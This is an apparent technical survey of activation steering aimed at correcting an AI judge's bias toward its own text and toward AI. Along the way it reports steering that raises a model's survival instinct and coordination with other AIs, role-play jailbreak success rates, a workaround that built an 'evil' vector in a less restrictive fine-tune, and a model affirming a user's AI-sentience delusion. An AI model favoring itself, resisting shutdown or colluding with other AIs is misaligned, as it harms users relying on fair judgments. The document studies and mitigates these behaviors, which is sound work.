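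The self-favoring option must be A in half of the pairs and B in the other half, so that the effect of the letters cancels out. Suppose s is the part of the difference that comes from favoring oneself, and d is the difference between the activations of "A" and "B". A pair contributes s + d when the self-favoring option is A and s − d when it is B, so an even split gives an average of s. If the self-favoring option is A in 70% of the pairs, the average is s + 0.4d, and subtracting the vector will also push the judge toward "B".

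Panickssery and colleagues checked for this by plotting the activations. The activations always clustered by letter, and about a third of the way up the layers they also began to separate by behavior, which suggests that the network represents more than the letter from that point on. A set of judgments whose activations never separate by behavior is unlikely to give a useful vector.

Two of their seven behaviors concern AI. The table shows the average probability, over 50 test questions, that Llama 2 13B gave to the answer matching each behavior.

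| Behavior | System prompt | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | None | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | Encourages it | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Survival instinct | None | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Survival instinct | Encourages it | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

Adding the vectors had a much larger effect than subtracting them. Without a system prompt, subtraction lowered coordination with other AIs by only 0.02. Subtraction had a larger effect when a prompt had first raised the behavior, and it almost canceled the prompt's effect on survival instinct. A weak result from subtraction may therefore mean only that there was little of the behavior to remove, so a correction needs testing on questions where the bias is known to be large.

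Reversing the sign of the steering strength does not always reverse the effect. The sycophancy score fell from 0.63 without steering to 0.56 with the vector subtracted, but it also fell to 0.60 with the vector added. A researcher who tested only subtraction would have concluded that the vector controlled sycophancy as intended.

A vector built from answer letters may also work less well on written advice. Panickssery and colleagues found effects on free-form answers, but *Sweep Less, Steer More* cites limited transfer in earlier work and computes its vectors from whole responses instead. Letter pairs suit a judge that replies "A" or "B", but whole responses are closer to how a model is used when it recommends careers or explains a verdict at length.

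### A vector trained on the verdict

The difference of means has a precise justification. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) proves that it minimizes the average of

‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖²

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the two activations of a pair. In other words, it is the best single shift for moving the activations without the behavior onto those with it, if squared distance is the measure. Nothing in that objective refers to the model's verdict. The shift could be accurate and still have little effect on what the model answers.

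A researcher can instead train the vector directly on the verdict. The model's weights stay fixed, and gradient descent (repeated small adjustments that reduce an error) changes only v. One suitable error is

L(v) = −log P(w | x, v) − log[1 − P(r | x, v)]

Here w is the wanted answer, r is the unwanted one, and P is the probability the model gives each answer while v is added to its activations. The first term falls as w becomes more likely, and the second falls as r becomes less likely. For a self-favoring judge, w would be the rival's text in cases where the gold judges prefer it. Cao and colleagues (2024) used a related method, bi-directional preference optimization, to train steering vectors on preferences.

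Training on the verdict also makes it easy to learn the wrong vector. Suppose the researcher adds v at the last layer and trains it to raise the probability of token w relative to token r. Under the earlier formula for next-token probabilities, v changes the log-odds of w over r by v·(γ(w) − γ(r)), where γ(w) and γ(r) are the tokens' fixed vectors. The quickest way to reduce the error is to move v along γ(w) − γ(r). If the wanted answer is always "B", this is the direction for writing "B" instead of "A", and the resulting vector would correct every verdict in the training set without changing any bias.

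Showing each pair in both orders removes that shortcut, but others remain, such as preferring the shorter text if the rival's texts happen to be shorter. The same problem exists in the middle layers, though the algebra is more complicated, because any direction that produces the wanted answer lowers the error. Training pairs should therefore include cases where the judge's own text is better, with that text as the wanted answer. Capping the length of v also helps, since a long enough vector can force almost any reply.

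### Where to steer, and how strongly

A network computes the first token of its reply from the activation at the last token of the prompt. If the judge replies with a single letter, steering that starts at the first generated token can't affect the verdict. *Steering Awareness* (2025) adds its vectors at the last prompt token, about two-thirds of the way up the layers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) extracts and adds its vector at the position just before the answer. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) extracts the vector at the answer letter but adds it at the last token.

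If the judge explains its reasons before giving a verdict, steering has to continue through the explanation. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) starts steering where the answer begins and continues through every later token. That may still be too late in some cases, because a model's activations could encode that a text is its own while it processes the text, many tokens before the verdict, and later layers can still use those activations. Steering at the candidate texts as well would test this.

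The strength has to be large enough to have an effect but small enough that the model can still make the judgment. Its effect also depends on the vector's length. *Steering Awareness* keeps the length that results from averaging, while *How Far Can You Steer?* rescales the vector. The vector in the three-dimensional example has length 3, so a strength of 1 would move the activation by 3 units. If the researcher had rescaled the vector to length 1, the same strength would move the activation by 1 unit.

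*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyzes a simplified model and finds that, as steering strength increases, most of the tokens a vector favors become more likely at first and then less likely, while one keeps rising. This happens because the favored tokens also compete with one another. Suppose a judge gives one-word ratings, and a vector favors "adequate" a little and "poor" twice as much. In the table, each token's starting probability is multiplied by exp(αk), with k = 0 for "good", 1 for "adequate" and 2 for "poor", and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%.

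| Strength α | "good" | "adequate" | "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 1 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 2 | 17% | 24% | 59% |
| 3 | 3% | 13% | 84% |

At a steering strength of 3, the judge calls nearly everything poor. Its measured bias toward its own work would be close to zero, but it would be almost useless as a judge. A researcher would catch this by tracking all the judge's decisions as the strength rises, including those where it was right to prefer its own text. Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strengths for a similar reason, after both GPT-4 and human readers found that stronger steering made the writing worse.

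### Subtraction and removal

The formula for removal is

h′ = h − (u·h)u

Unlike subtraction, this needs no strength, and it takes more from activations that carry more of the trait. It does assume that a projection of zero is neutral. In the three-dimensional example, fair responses had an average projection of 1.33, so setting it to zero would push the model past fairness. The researcher can instead reset the projection to the fair average m:

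h′ = h − (u·h − m)u

The table applies these operations to a biased activation, (5, 0, 1), and to the fair average, (2, 2, 1).

| Operation | Biased activation, projection from 4 | Fair activation, projection from 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract v once | 1 | −1.67 |
| Remove the projection | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to the fair average | 1.33 | 1.33 |

Resetting corrects the biased activation and leaves the fair one alone. Activation capping with a maximum of 1.33 would do the same here.

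Removal and resetting both make the activation's value along the direction constant, which loses information if the model also uses that direction for something else. For example, an AI system is sometimes the better choice, and if the network represents evidence of this along the same direction as its bias, a constant value discards the evidence too. Subtraction preserves the differences between cases because it moves every activation by the same amount.

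Removing the direction at one layer may also fail to last, because later layers can write it back. To keep it out, a researcher has to remove it at every later layer too, which increases the chance of damaging something useful.

### Steering only when the question concerns AI

A judge that mostly grades poems and tax advice has no need for a correction about AI. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method that switches steering on only for certain prompts. It uses two vectors: a condition vector c, which detects the kind of prompt, and a behavior vector v, which changes the response. The formula is

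h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here proj_c h is the part of the activation that lies along c, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is higher when two vectors point in more similar directions. The function f is 1 if the similarity passes a threshold θ and 0 otherwise. Once the condition is met, the method adds v at every later step of the response.

Lee and colleagues wanted models to refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They built the condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. They then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether to steer above or below it by a search over the training prompts. In Hermes 2 Pro, steering turned on when the similarity at layer 7 fell below 0.048. The table shows how often three of the models refused before and after steering.

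| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Adding the same refusal vector without a condition made the models refuse both kinds of prompt more often.

To adapt this to judgments about AI, a researcher would need prompts about AI and closely matched prompts about something else. Lee and colleagues did something similar when they rewrote 1,300 ordinary prompts for each of five topics, including legal opinions and health advice. The library question could appear once with an AI system and once with a second team of archivists, so that the condition vector captures the presence of AI rather than cataloging.

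AI may be difficult to separate from other topics, because questions about it overlap with questions about search engines, spreadsheets and factory robots. When Lee and colleagues made a model refuse everything outside one topic, the method worked better for hate speech, which is unlike the other topics, than for legal opinions, which are closer to them.

### When the detector is wrong

If the detector misses a question about AI, the model answers with its full bias. This does more harm when the judge compares scores across cases. Suppose two companies offer the same product to the city that is screening benefit claims. One calls it an AI system, so the detector fires and steering lowers the score from 8 to 6. The other calls it an "automated eligibility engine", the detector misses it, and the score stays at 8. Without steering, the two products would have tied. Vendors would also learn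 to avoid the words that trigger the detector.

If the detector fires on an unrelated question, subtraction can distort a judgment that needed no correction. Even a good detector can make many such errors, because most questions have nothing to do with AI. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions concern AI, and that the detector catches 90% of them but also fires on 2% of the rest. It would fire correctly 45 times and wrongly 19 times, so about 30% of its interventions would be mistakes. Resetting or limiting the projection would make these mistakes less harmful, since an activation that is already fair needs little correction.

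Conditional steering also interferes with the matched prompts that measure the bias, because the detector turns steering on for the version with the AI system but not for the version with the clerks. Any vector that lowers scores would then close the gap, including one that just makes the model rate everything lower. Researchers should first steer both versions without the detector. If only the AI system's score falls, it is reasonable to add the detector.

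The detector's output can also determine the direction of steering. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) uses a detector that estimates whether an argument is logically valid, then subtracts the vector for valid arguments and adds it for invalid ones. A refined version raised a small Llama model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. Judges might also benefit from this approach, since some mark their own text down. But distinguishing an undeserved preference from a deserved one already requires most of the evaluation a judge would make, so it may be simpler to use the detector's output as the judgment.

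*GAPS* (2026) replaces the single switch with a separate one for each entry in the activation. It steers only the entries that distinguish the wanted property from the unwanted one, and only when their current values look more like the unwanted one. Applied to judgments, this method would test for the bias itself rather than for the mention of AI, as a topic detector does, so a product described as an "eligibility engine" could still trigger the correction if the model was favoring it.

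### Which traits yield a vector

Every method so far assumes that the researcher can produce a contrast. The audit that Zeng and colleagues published in July 2026 shows how often this works. They ran the persona-vector procedure on 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and scored the responses from 0 to 100 at six strengths between 0 and 2.5. They sorted the traits into three groups:

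- Natural traits scored at least 70 without steering, and steering raised them by 10 points or less.
- Steerable traits scored below 70 without steering, and steering raised them by 10 points or more.
- Intractable traits scored below 70 and rose by 10 points or less, or the procedure could not produce a usable contrast.

| Kind of trait | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
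|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General style and character (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Work as an agent (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits are mostly those that developers train for. All nine agent traits, such as being resourceful, goal-oriented and ethical, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the clinician traits as desirable, and six of those were natural in both models. Steering most affected habits that training discourages. Exaggeration rose most, by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss.

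Zeng and colleagues could not build an "evil" vector in gpt-oss because the model refused to write any evil examples, so there was nothing to average. They instead built the vector in a publicly available variant fine-tuned to be less restrictive, and added it to the original model. That model's evil score then averaged 62, with a spread of 44 points because it still refused some of the time. A model might likewise refuse to play an assistant that favors AI over people, and a less restrictive variant could supply the missing examples.

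A corrective vector may have to work alongside others, such as one that reduces flattery. The audit tested all 171 pairs of the 19 general traits in Qwen, applying both vectors at full strength in the same layer. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one suppressed the other in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. All 40 failures involved two steerable traits. The average cosine similarity of these pairs was slightly positive, at 0.24, so opposing directions don't explain the failures. The combined push may have been too strong, but Zeng and colleagues did not repeat the test at lower strengths. Feng and colleagues had more success in experiments described by Lambert, where adding vectors for outgoing and inventive behavior raised both traits.

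The labels also have limits because gpt-oss-20b scored all the responses, including its own. Its scores did follow the same trends as GPT-4.1-mini's on responses from a third model. More important for judges, the audit only *added* vectors. A trait that already scores 90 out of 100 has little room to rise, so the label "natural" does not mean that subtracting the vector would fail.

Favoring AI could well be natural in this sense, given how consistently models overestimate AI salaries. A trait that is always on is hard to contrast because it appears in both sets of responses. Suppose the difference between the two average activations is

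v = (t⁺ − t⁻)s + e

where s is the direction of the bias, t⁺ and t⁻ are its levels in the two sets, and e is everything else that differs, such as tone or length. If the opposed prompt works, the levels might be 90 and 10, and the bias contributes 80 units to the vector. If the model goes on favoring AI when told to be fair, they might be 90 and 75, and the bias contributes only 15. With an e of 10 units in both cases, the unrelated part grows from an eighth of the size of the bias to two-thirds. Collecting more responses doesn't help if the difference in tone is systematic.

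The researcher can catch a small gap between the two sets by checking the judge scores before computing a vector. A more explicit opposed prompt, such as one that makes the model list the error rates before choosing, might widen the gap. The researcher could also write the fair responses by hand and run the model over them to collect the activations. Another option is to fine-tune a copy of the model to judge fairly and take the vector from that copy, as Zeng and colleagues did with a less scrupulous copy.

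## Internal representations that could serve as the model's self-image

Building a vector from biased and fair answers requires getting the model to produce both. Researchers can instead look for the activations with which a model represents itself, then test whether they affect its judgments. Published work describes three candidates. The self-recognition vector separates text a model labels as its own from text it attributes to others, the Assistant Axis separates the Assistant persona from other characters, and a direction for self-referential processing separates self-examination from ordinary description. None of these contrasts involves a judgment of merit, so researchers have to establish any link to self-favoring separately.

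### The self-recognition vector

If a judge model favors a text because it wrote that text, its network must somehow represent the authorship. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) looked for this representation in a small chat model from Meta and in its base model, the version before post-training. They had the models summarize news stories, answer questions from Wikipedia passages and continue documents that a person had begun. They then showed a model one text at a time and asked whether the model had written it. The table shows how often the model gave a higher probability of "Yes" to its own text than to a person's text on the same item. Guessing would score 50%.

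| Texts | Chat model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| CNN news summaries | 57.2% | 50.0% |
| XSUM news summaries | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Answers from Wikipedia passages | 52.3% | 49.5% |
| Continued documents | 65.8% | 48.5% |

The chat model beat chance on everything except the Wikipedia answers, while the base model never beat chance. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that the chat model learned what its own writing looks like from exposure to its own output during post-training.

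The chat model's ability to recognize its own writing has a limit that matters for judges. When the researchers showed it two texts side by side, trimmed to the same length, it could still tell its own from a person's, but it largely lost the ability to tell its own from another chat model's. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports a similar failure in ten models, which did little better than chance when asked which of the ten had written a text. When asked only whether a text was their own, most scored below 90%, the accuracy a model would get by always answering "no" if it had written one text in ten. Some almost never said a text was their own.

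A model may represent authorship internally even when it answers that it has written nothing. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) describes signals of a model's own authorship that are spread across the network and linearly separable in activation space. Verbal answers alone therefore can't rule out an internal representation of authorship that affects the model's verdicts.

### How the vector was isolated

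Ackerman and Panickssery took 734 pairs of texts, one by the chat model and one by a person, that the model had already attributed correctly with high confidence. They asked the model again who wrote each text, this time giving it two lettered answers, such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it", and varying the wording and the letters. The model got both texts right in 290 pairs. The vector is the average difference, over those 290 pairs, between the activations for the model's own text and for the person's. The most useful position for taking the activations was the last token before the answer.

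Part of that difference could come from the wording of the answer, because a model about to claim a text as its own is also about to produce a particular letter or a word such as "me". The researchers therefore measured how activations differ between "A" and "B", "Yes" and "No", or "I" and "He" on simple unrelated prompts. They combined these differences into a nuisance vector and removed the self-recognition vector's component along it, using the same formula that removes a direction from an activation.

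The cleaning was incomplete. In one test, the model had to pick the Roman numeral for one, with V as option A and I as option B. It answered correctly without steering but picked V when the vector was added, apparently because the vector still steered it toward the letter A.

### Changing what the model claims

Adding the vector at layers 14 to 16, about halfway up the network, with a strength of 3 to 6, made the model claim to have written every text, including those by others, while subtracting it made the model deny having written any. Stronger steering worked less well. At layer 16, a strength of 10 led the model to claim only about 80% of the texts it had not written, compared with about 35% without steering.

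Adding a vector can force an answer even if the network does not normally use that vector. To test whether the model uses this one, Ackerman and Panickssery set the activation's projection onto it to zero at layer 16. Authorship claims fell from about 50% to under 30% across texts the model had written and texts it had not. Zeroing the projection had no effect on unrelated questions in the same format, or in the base model.

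They also steered the text the model was reading, but not the answer position, in a method they call coloring. Applying the vector to every token of the text at every layer changed the model's answers in both directions. Coloring worked even when the model had to say which of two texts it had written. The possible answers in that task are "1" and "2", so the vector can't have worked just by making a phrase like "I wrote it" more likely.

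Coloring is the most promising result for correcting a judge, because a judge also reads candidate texts and then gives a verdict that doesn't mention authorship. Subtracting the vector from the judge's own candidate might make the network process it as someone else's text.

On the continued documents, the vector's activation on the model's own text had a correlation of only 0.108 with the probability of the model claiming that text, which accounts for about 1% of the variation. Removing the vector from the texts lowered the model's confidence in the right answer in 53% to 58% of trials, depending on the test, where 50% would mean no effect. The vector can strongly influence the model's judgments, but the network evidently uses other information as well.

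### What else the vector carries

The texts that activated the vector most were cheerful and supportive, such as advice on regaining control of one's life. The texts at the negative end were either hostile or technically dense. These are roughly the styles that post-training encourages and discourages. At very high steering strengths, the model repeated the word "good" dozens of times. Subtracting the vector might therefore lower a judge's rating of any friendly, polite answer, including one written by another model.

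The vector affects the model's claims about its identity as well as about authorship. The model said it was Optimus Prime, a robot developed by Tesla, when the vector was added, and denied being Meta's language model when it was subtracted. But when Ackerman and Panickssery asked for the best AI assistant, adding the vector did not make the model name itself, and its answers stayed objective until the strength was high enough to produce nonsense. Although this was a single question in an appendix, it is the closest the paper comes to testing self-favoring, and the result suggests that a network can represent its own identity separately from the judgment that it is the best.

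Dampening the vector is a plausible remedy when a judge compares its own text with a person's and rates its own higher because it recognizes the text as its own. It is less promising when both texts come from chat models, since the model could hardly tell those apart once their lengths matched. Dampening would also do little for a judge that likes its own style without connecting that style to itself.

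The sign of the correction also needs testing. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes shifting texts along a direction that separates AI-written from human-written text. The shift changed the models' answers more than control directions did in only six of 17 cases, and in all six, moving the text toward "AI" made the model answer "human" more often. The evidence in each case is weak, and none of the six results would remain significant after correcting for 17 tests. But a developer who assumed such a direction worked as labeled and subtracted it could strengthen the attribution they wanted to weaken.

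### Recognizing a character

When the model recognizes its own text, it may be recognizing only a character's writing style. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence news summaries as 22 characters, then asked the model, answering as the default Assistant, whether it had written each one. Its average probability of claiming the text was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries and 0.05 for the pirate's. Across all 22 characters, this probability tended to be lower the further the character's activations were from the Assistant's, with a correlation of −0.88.

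The Assistant claimed the base model's summaries about as confidently as its own. A claim of authorship seems to mean something like "the Assistant could have written this", though G. also finds that the predictability of the text plays a part. The result is a correlation and does not identify the circuit behind the claims, but it is a reason to look for the model's self-image in the Assistant persona.

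### Mapping the Assistant among other characters

In *The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues compared that persona with 275 other roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They wrote five system prompts for each role and paired every prompt with the same 240 questions, which produced 1,200 responses per role. They also collected 1,200 responses from each model in its default persona.

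As in the persona-vector procedure, the researchers filtered the responses with a judge model and averaged the activations over the remaining ones to get a vector for each role. They counted full and partial performances of the same role separately, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

Lu and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the main differences among the roles. This method finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variance between roles, a small number for activations with thousands of entries.

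The first component was nearly the same in all three models. Roles such as the bard, the ghost and the trickster lie toward one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant lie toward the other. The default Assistant is almost at the evaluator's end, only 0.03 away on a scale where the two most extreme roles mark 0 and 1. It is less extreme on the other components, where it is 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest end.

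The first component may not have this meaning in every model, so Lu and colleagues recommend calculating the axis directly:

a = m − (1/R) Σ rᵢ

Here m is the average activation of the default Assistant, rᵢ is the vector for role i, and R is the number of roles the model played fully. At the middle layer, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 in all three models.

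Some of what the axis encodes is already present in base models, before post-training creates the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from two chat models, added it to the corresponding base models, and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often a religious or spiritual purpose. The researchers suggest that the axis initially represents helpful human characters and becomes associated with being an AI only in post-training. A shift along the axis therefore reflects both the model's representation of itself as an AI and traits, such as patience, that a helpful human could share.

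### Steering away from the Assistant

To test whether the axis controls character, the researchers gave each model 50 roles that it would normally play while still identifying as an AI, such as a lawyer or a debugger. They asked questions like "Who are you?" while steering the models away from the Assistant. Qwen in the role of an economist replied that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to come from São Paulo. In the role of a debugger, the steered model called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years' experience.

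When steered, Qwen mostly invented human lives for itself, Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman identities, and Llama did each equally often. At extreme steering strengths, Gemma and Llama shifted to mystical, poetic prose.

Steering toward the Assistant made models harder to manipulate with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character willing to help with something harmful. Between 65.3% and 88.5% of these worked on the unsteered models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. This steering substantially lowered the jailbreaks' success rate, usually because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless. Steering away from the Assistant raised it slightly.

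### Activation capping

Constant steering toward the Assistant risks hurting a model's capabilities, according to Anthropic. Activation capping intervenes only when the model has moved too far away. At each chosen layer, it applies

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1 and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If the projection h·v is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 1, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 2.0, so it stays as it is. An activation with a projection of 0.3 has 0.7v, or (0.42, 0.56), added to it, and its projection becomes 1. Replacing min with max turns the floor into a ceiling.

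Lu and colleagues calculated the projections of 912,000 responses and tried several percentiles as the floor. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harmful responses and preserving capabilities. Capping a single layer did little, so they capped eight adjacent layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and sixteen in Llama (56 to 71 of 80). They did not report capping results for Gemma.

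With these settings, harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, though Anthropic gives the reduction as roughly 50% in its summary of the work. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and slightly better on some of them. The researchers selected the settings based on results on these same measures, so the gain might be smaller on new prompts.

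Capping also helped in a conversation that comes close to self-favoring. A simulated user pressed Qwen to admit that it was conscious and grew convinced that they had discovered a theory of AI sentience. As Qwen's activations moved away from the Assistant end, it began to agree and called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind. With capping, Qwen discussed the question more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. Capping may therefore restrain a model's grander claims about AI, if those claims come from drifting away from the Assistant persona.

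### Being in character and having a high opinion of oneself

The Assistant Axis measures how close the model is to its Assistant persona, not how favorably it judges itself. A model playing a pirate scores low whether the pirate boasts or belittles himself. A model that recommends AI for every job in the Assistant's usual helpful tone would score high. Trabelsi and colleagues got inflated salary estimates for AI jobs from plain requests, and nothing in those requests called for another persona.

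The two properties are somewhat related. In Gemma and Llama, the narcissist is among the roles least similar to the default Assistant. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) reports that when models were asked what they would improve in themselves, every model put self-esteem last, while moral qualities came first. The models may have considered their self-esteem sufficient already, thought it was not part of an assistant's job, or learned not to express pride. Self-reports can't distinguish between these explanations. Open boasting does seem out of character for the Assistant, but that is weak evidence of whether it subtly favors AI when estimating a salary.

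Dampening the Assistant persona in a judge would mean steering the model toward the other end of the axis. That would also move it away from roles that involve judging, because the evaluator, examiner and reviewer are among the roles nearest the Assistant. The judge would probably become theatrical, invent a biography for itself and have weaker safeguards. Capping toward the Assistant is safer, but it can only help with bias that appears when the model drifts away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues did not test either intervention on self-favoring judgments.

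Readings along the axis are also hard to interpret when the questions concern the model itself. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, coding and writing kept the models near the Assistant end, while therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions of AI moved them away. The most recent user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the model's position, and messages that pressed the model to reflect on its own nature were followed by some of the lowest readings. A question about shutdown could therefore lower the reading without any change in how much the model favors itself.

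Coding may not reliably keep the Assistant persona stable over longer periods. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports changes in the persona's behavior during long programming sessions. It covers 23 frontier models from ten organizations and finds large differences between the models.

### Parts of the Assistant that survive role-play

Giving the model another character may not remove the Assistant. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (*Many Are My Names*, 2026) studied this in Gemma-3-4B-IT with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation into a small number of learned directions called features. They compared the model as the Assistant, as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy) and as the narrator of a story.

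The model kept a core set of Assistant features while it played a character, and added features for the character's style and subject. Characters in the stories it narrated lacked that core. When the researchers steered with individual features, a few returned the model to the Assistant persona. Adding one of these early in the network could make the model stop playing a character, such as a dog or a teacher, and comment on how it would play the part. The researchers confirmed their main findings in Llama-3.1-8B.

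The simple remedy of telling the judge to act as a neutral referee would probably leave much of the Assistant in place if the referee is a role the model plays. A developer could instead ask for a story in which a referee compares the two texts, since narrated characters did not carry the Assistant core. It is unknown whether that would produce fairer verdicts, and it might make the judging worse. The features also suggest that "the Assistant" is several things in the network, so a single axis is a summary of them.

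### A direction for self-examination

A model might process questions about itself separately from recognizing its own text or keeping to its character. Dadfar, an independent researcher, looked for this in two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in *When Models Examine Themselves* (2026). Dadfar asked models to make 1,000 numbered observations, all in one response, of what happens when they process the question "What are you?", and to invent words for whatever they found.

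Dadfar derived the direction from the 8B model's activations on the word "glint". He asked the model to examine its own processing and report any "glints", and separately to describe light glinting off a lake at sunrise. He ran each request ten times and recorded the activation wherever the model wrote "glint". The average cosine similarity between activations was 0.96 within the self-examining group and 0.97 within the descriptive group, but only 0.53 between the two groups. The direction is the difference between the two groups' average activations, scaled to length 1.

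The direction also generalized to text that did not contain the word. In Dadfar's test, it almost completely separated 20 new prompts about the model's processing from 20 about other subjects. The one exception was a question about computer processors, which used the word "processing" often.

Adding the direction made the models write more introspectively. Dadfar steered the 70B model at layer 5 of 80 with a strength of 2.6 and counted words such as "loop", "pulse" and "shimmer" per 1,000 characters of its output.

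| Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral about what the model might find | 13.84 | 16.59 |
| Tells the model it has no inner life | 10.50 | 13.55 |

Steering added about three words per 1,000 characters under either prompt. Without steering, changing the prompt made a difference of 3.34 words per 1,000 characters. Dadfar describes the prompt's effect as twice that of steering because he measures both in standard deviations, but the two effects are close in word counts. By either measure, a sentence in the prompt had at least as large an effect as steering.

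When Dadfar subtracted the direction in the 8B model at a strength of 3, the model kept introspecting, but its text became incoherent, with 181 invented terms in fragmented sentences. The direction therefore did not switch self-examination on or off, and he suggests that it affects how the model integrates its account. This makes the direction poorly suited to correcting a judge's bias, since the judge has to stay coherent.

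### Nearly orthogonal to refusal

In the 70B model, Dadfar found that the direction connected with the model talking about itself is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.063 (an angle of 86.4 degrees). Moving an activation 2.6 units along one therefore changes its projection onto the other by only about 0.16. This suggests that the first direction is not just the refusal direction, which was a possibility because chat models often decline questions about themselves. The steered model also refused all three harmful requests he tried, though three is too few to establish that steering is safe.

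The low cosine shows that the direction differs from the refusal direction, but not that it represents the self. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and random pairs typically have a cosine of only 0.01 or 0.02.

Tests on other tasks give better evidence that the direction is specific. Adding it produced almost no introspective words when the model wrote code, gave a recipe or explained photosynthesis. Random directions did not produce the same first-person accounts of experience. But the prompts in the original contrast differ in subject as well as in self-reference, since one asks about hidden processes and the other about a lake. A person's meditation diary would be a stricter comparison, because it uses introspective vocabulary but isn't about the model.

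Dadfar's larger claim is that the words track what the network is doing. Across 50 unsteered runs of the 70B model, the number of words like "loop" correlated at 0.44 with how similar in size successive activations were. In texts about roller coasters and knitting, the same words were far more frequent, but the correlation was only 0.05. He says that such a correspondence doesn't amount to self-knowledge. The 70B experiments used a compressed version of the model, and he did not check the results at full precision.

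The direction is an unlikely target when a model is judging two summaries, because the model isn't examining itself and Dadfar's tests suggest that the direction does little outside self-examination. It might matter when a user asks the model whether a newer system should replace it, because that question can prompt the model to reflect on what it is. That reflection could still be modest or self-critical, so making the model less introspective would not necessarily make it less biased.

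The direction linked to introspective writing may also overlap with the Assistant Axis. Demands for self-reflection move models away from the Assistant, and strongly steering them further away produces mystical prose that resembles some of the introspective writing. A researcher could measure the cosine similarity between the two directions in the same model and layer, then check whether capping activations along the axis reduces the introspective vocabulary.

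| | Self-recognition vector | Assistant Axis | Self-referential direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Ackerman and Panickssery | *The Assistant Axis* | Dadfar |
| Models steered | Llama3-8b-Instruct | Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Contrast | The model's own text against a person's, when it attributes both correctly | The default Assistant against the average of the roles | "Glint" in self-examination against "glint" in a description |
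| Adding it | The model claims texts it did not write | The model keeps to the Assistant persona and resists jailbreaks | The model uses more introspective words |
| Subtracting it | The model denies texts it wrote | The model adopts other identities, then turns mystical | Introspection continues, but the text loses coherence |
| Could dampening reduce self-favoring? | Plausibly, when the judge favors a text because it recognizes it; doubtful between two chat models | Unlikely, since it also moves the model away from evaluator roles; capping toward the Assistant might limit bias caused by drift | Unlikely for comparing texts; untested for questions about the model's own future |

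## Checking that a direction encodes the self and not something else

When a researcher subtracts the average activation for other writers' text from the average for the model's own, the resulting vector captures more than authorship. The model's own texts may also be better, longer or easier for the model to predict, and the model may use different words when answering questions about them. A vector that includes any of these differences can change a judge's verdicts without affecting how the model represents itself.

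### Quality

Differences in text quality can bias the vector, just as an uneven split of answer letters can. Let s be what authorship adds to the difference in each pair, and q what better quality adds. If the model wrote the better text in 80% of the pairs, the vector is s + 0.6q. Subtracting it then makes any text look worse to the judge, as well as less like the judge's own writing. If the model wrote the better text in half the pairs, the quality term cancels.

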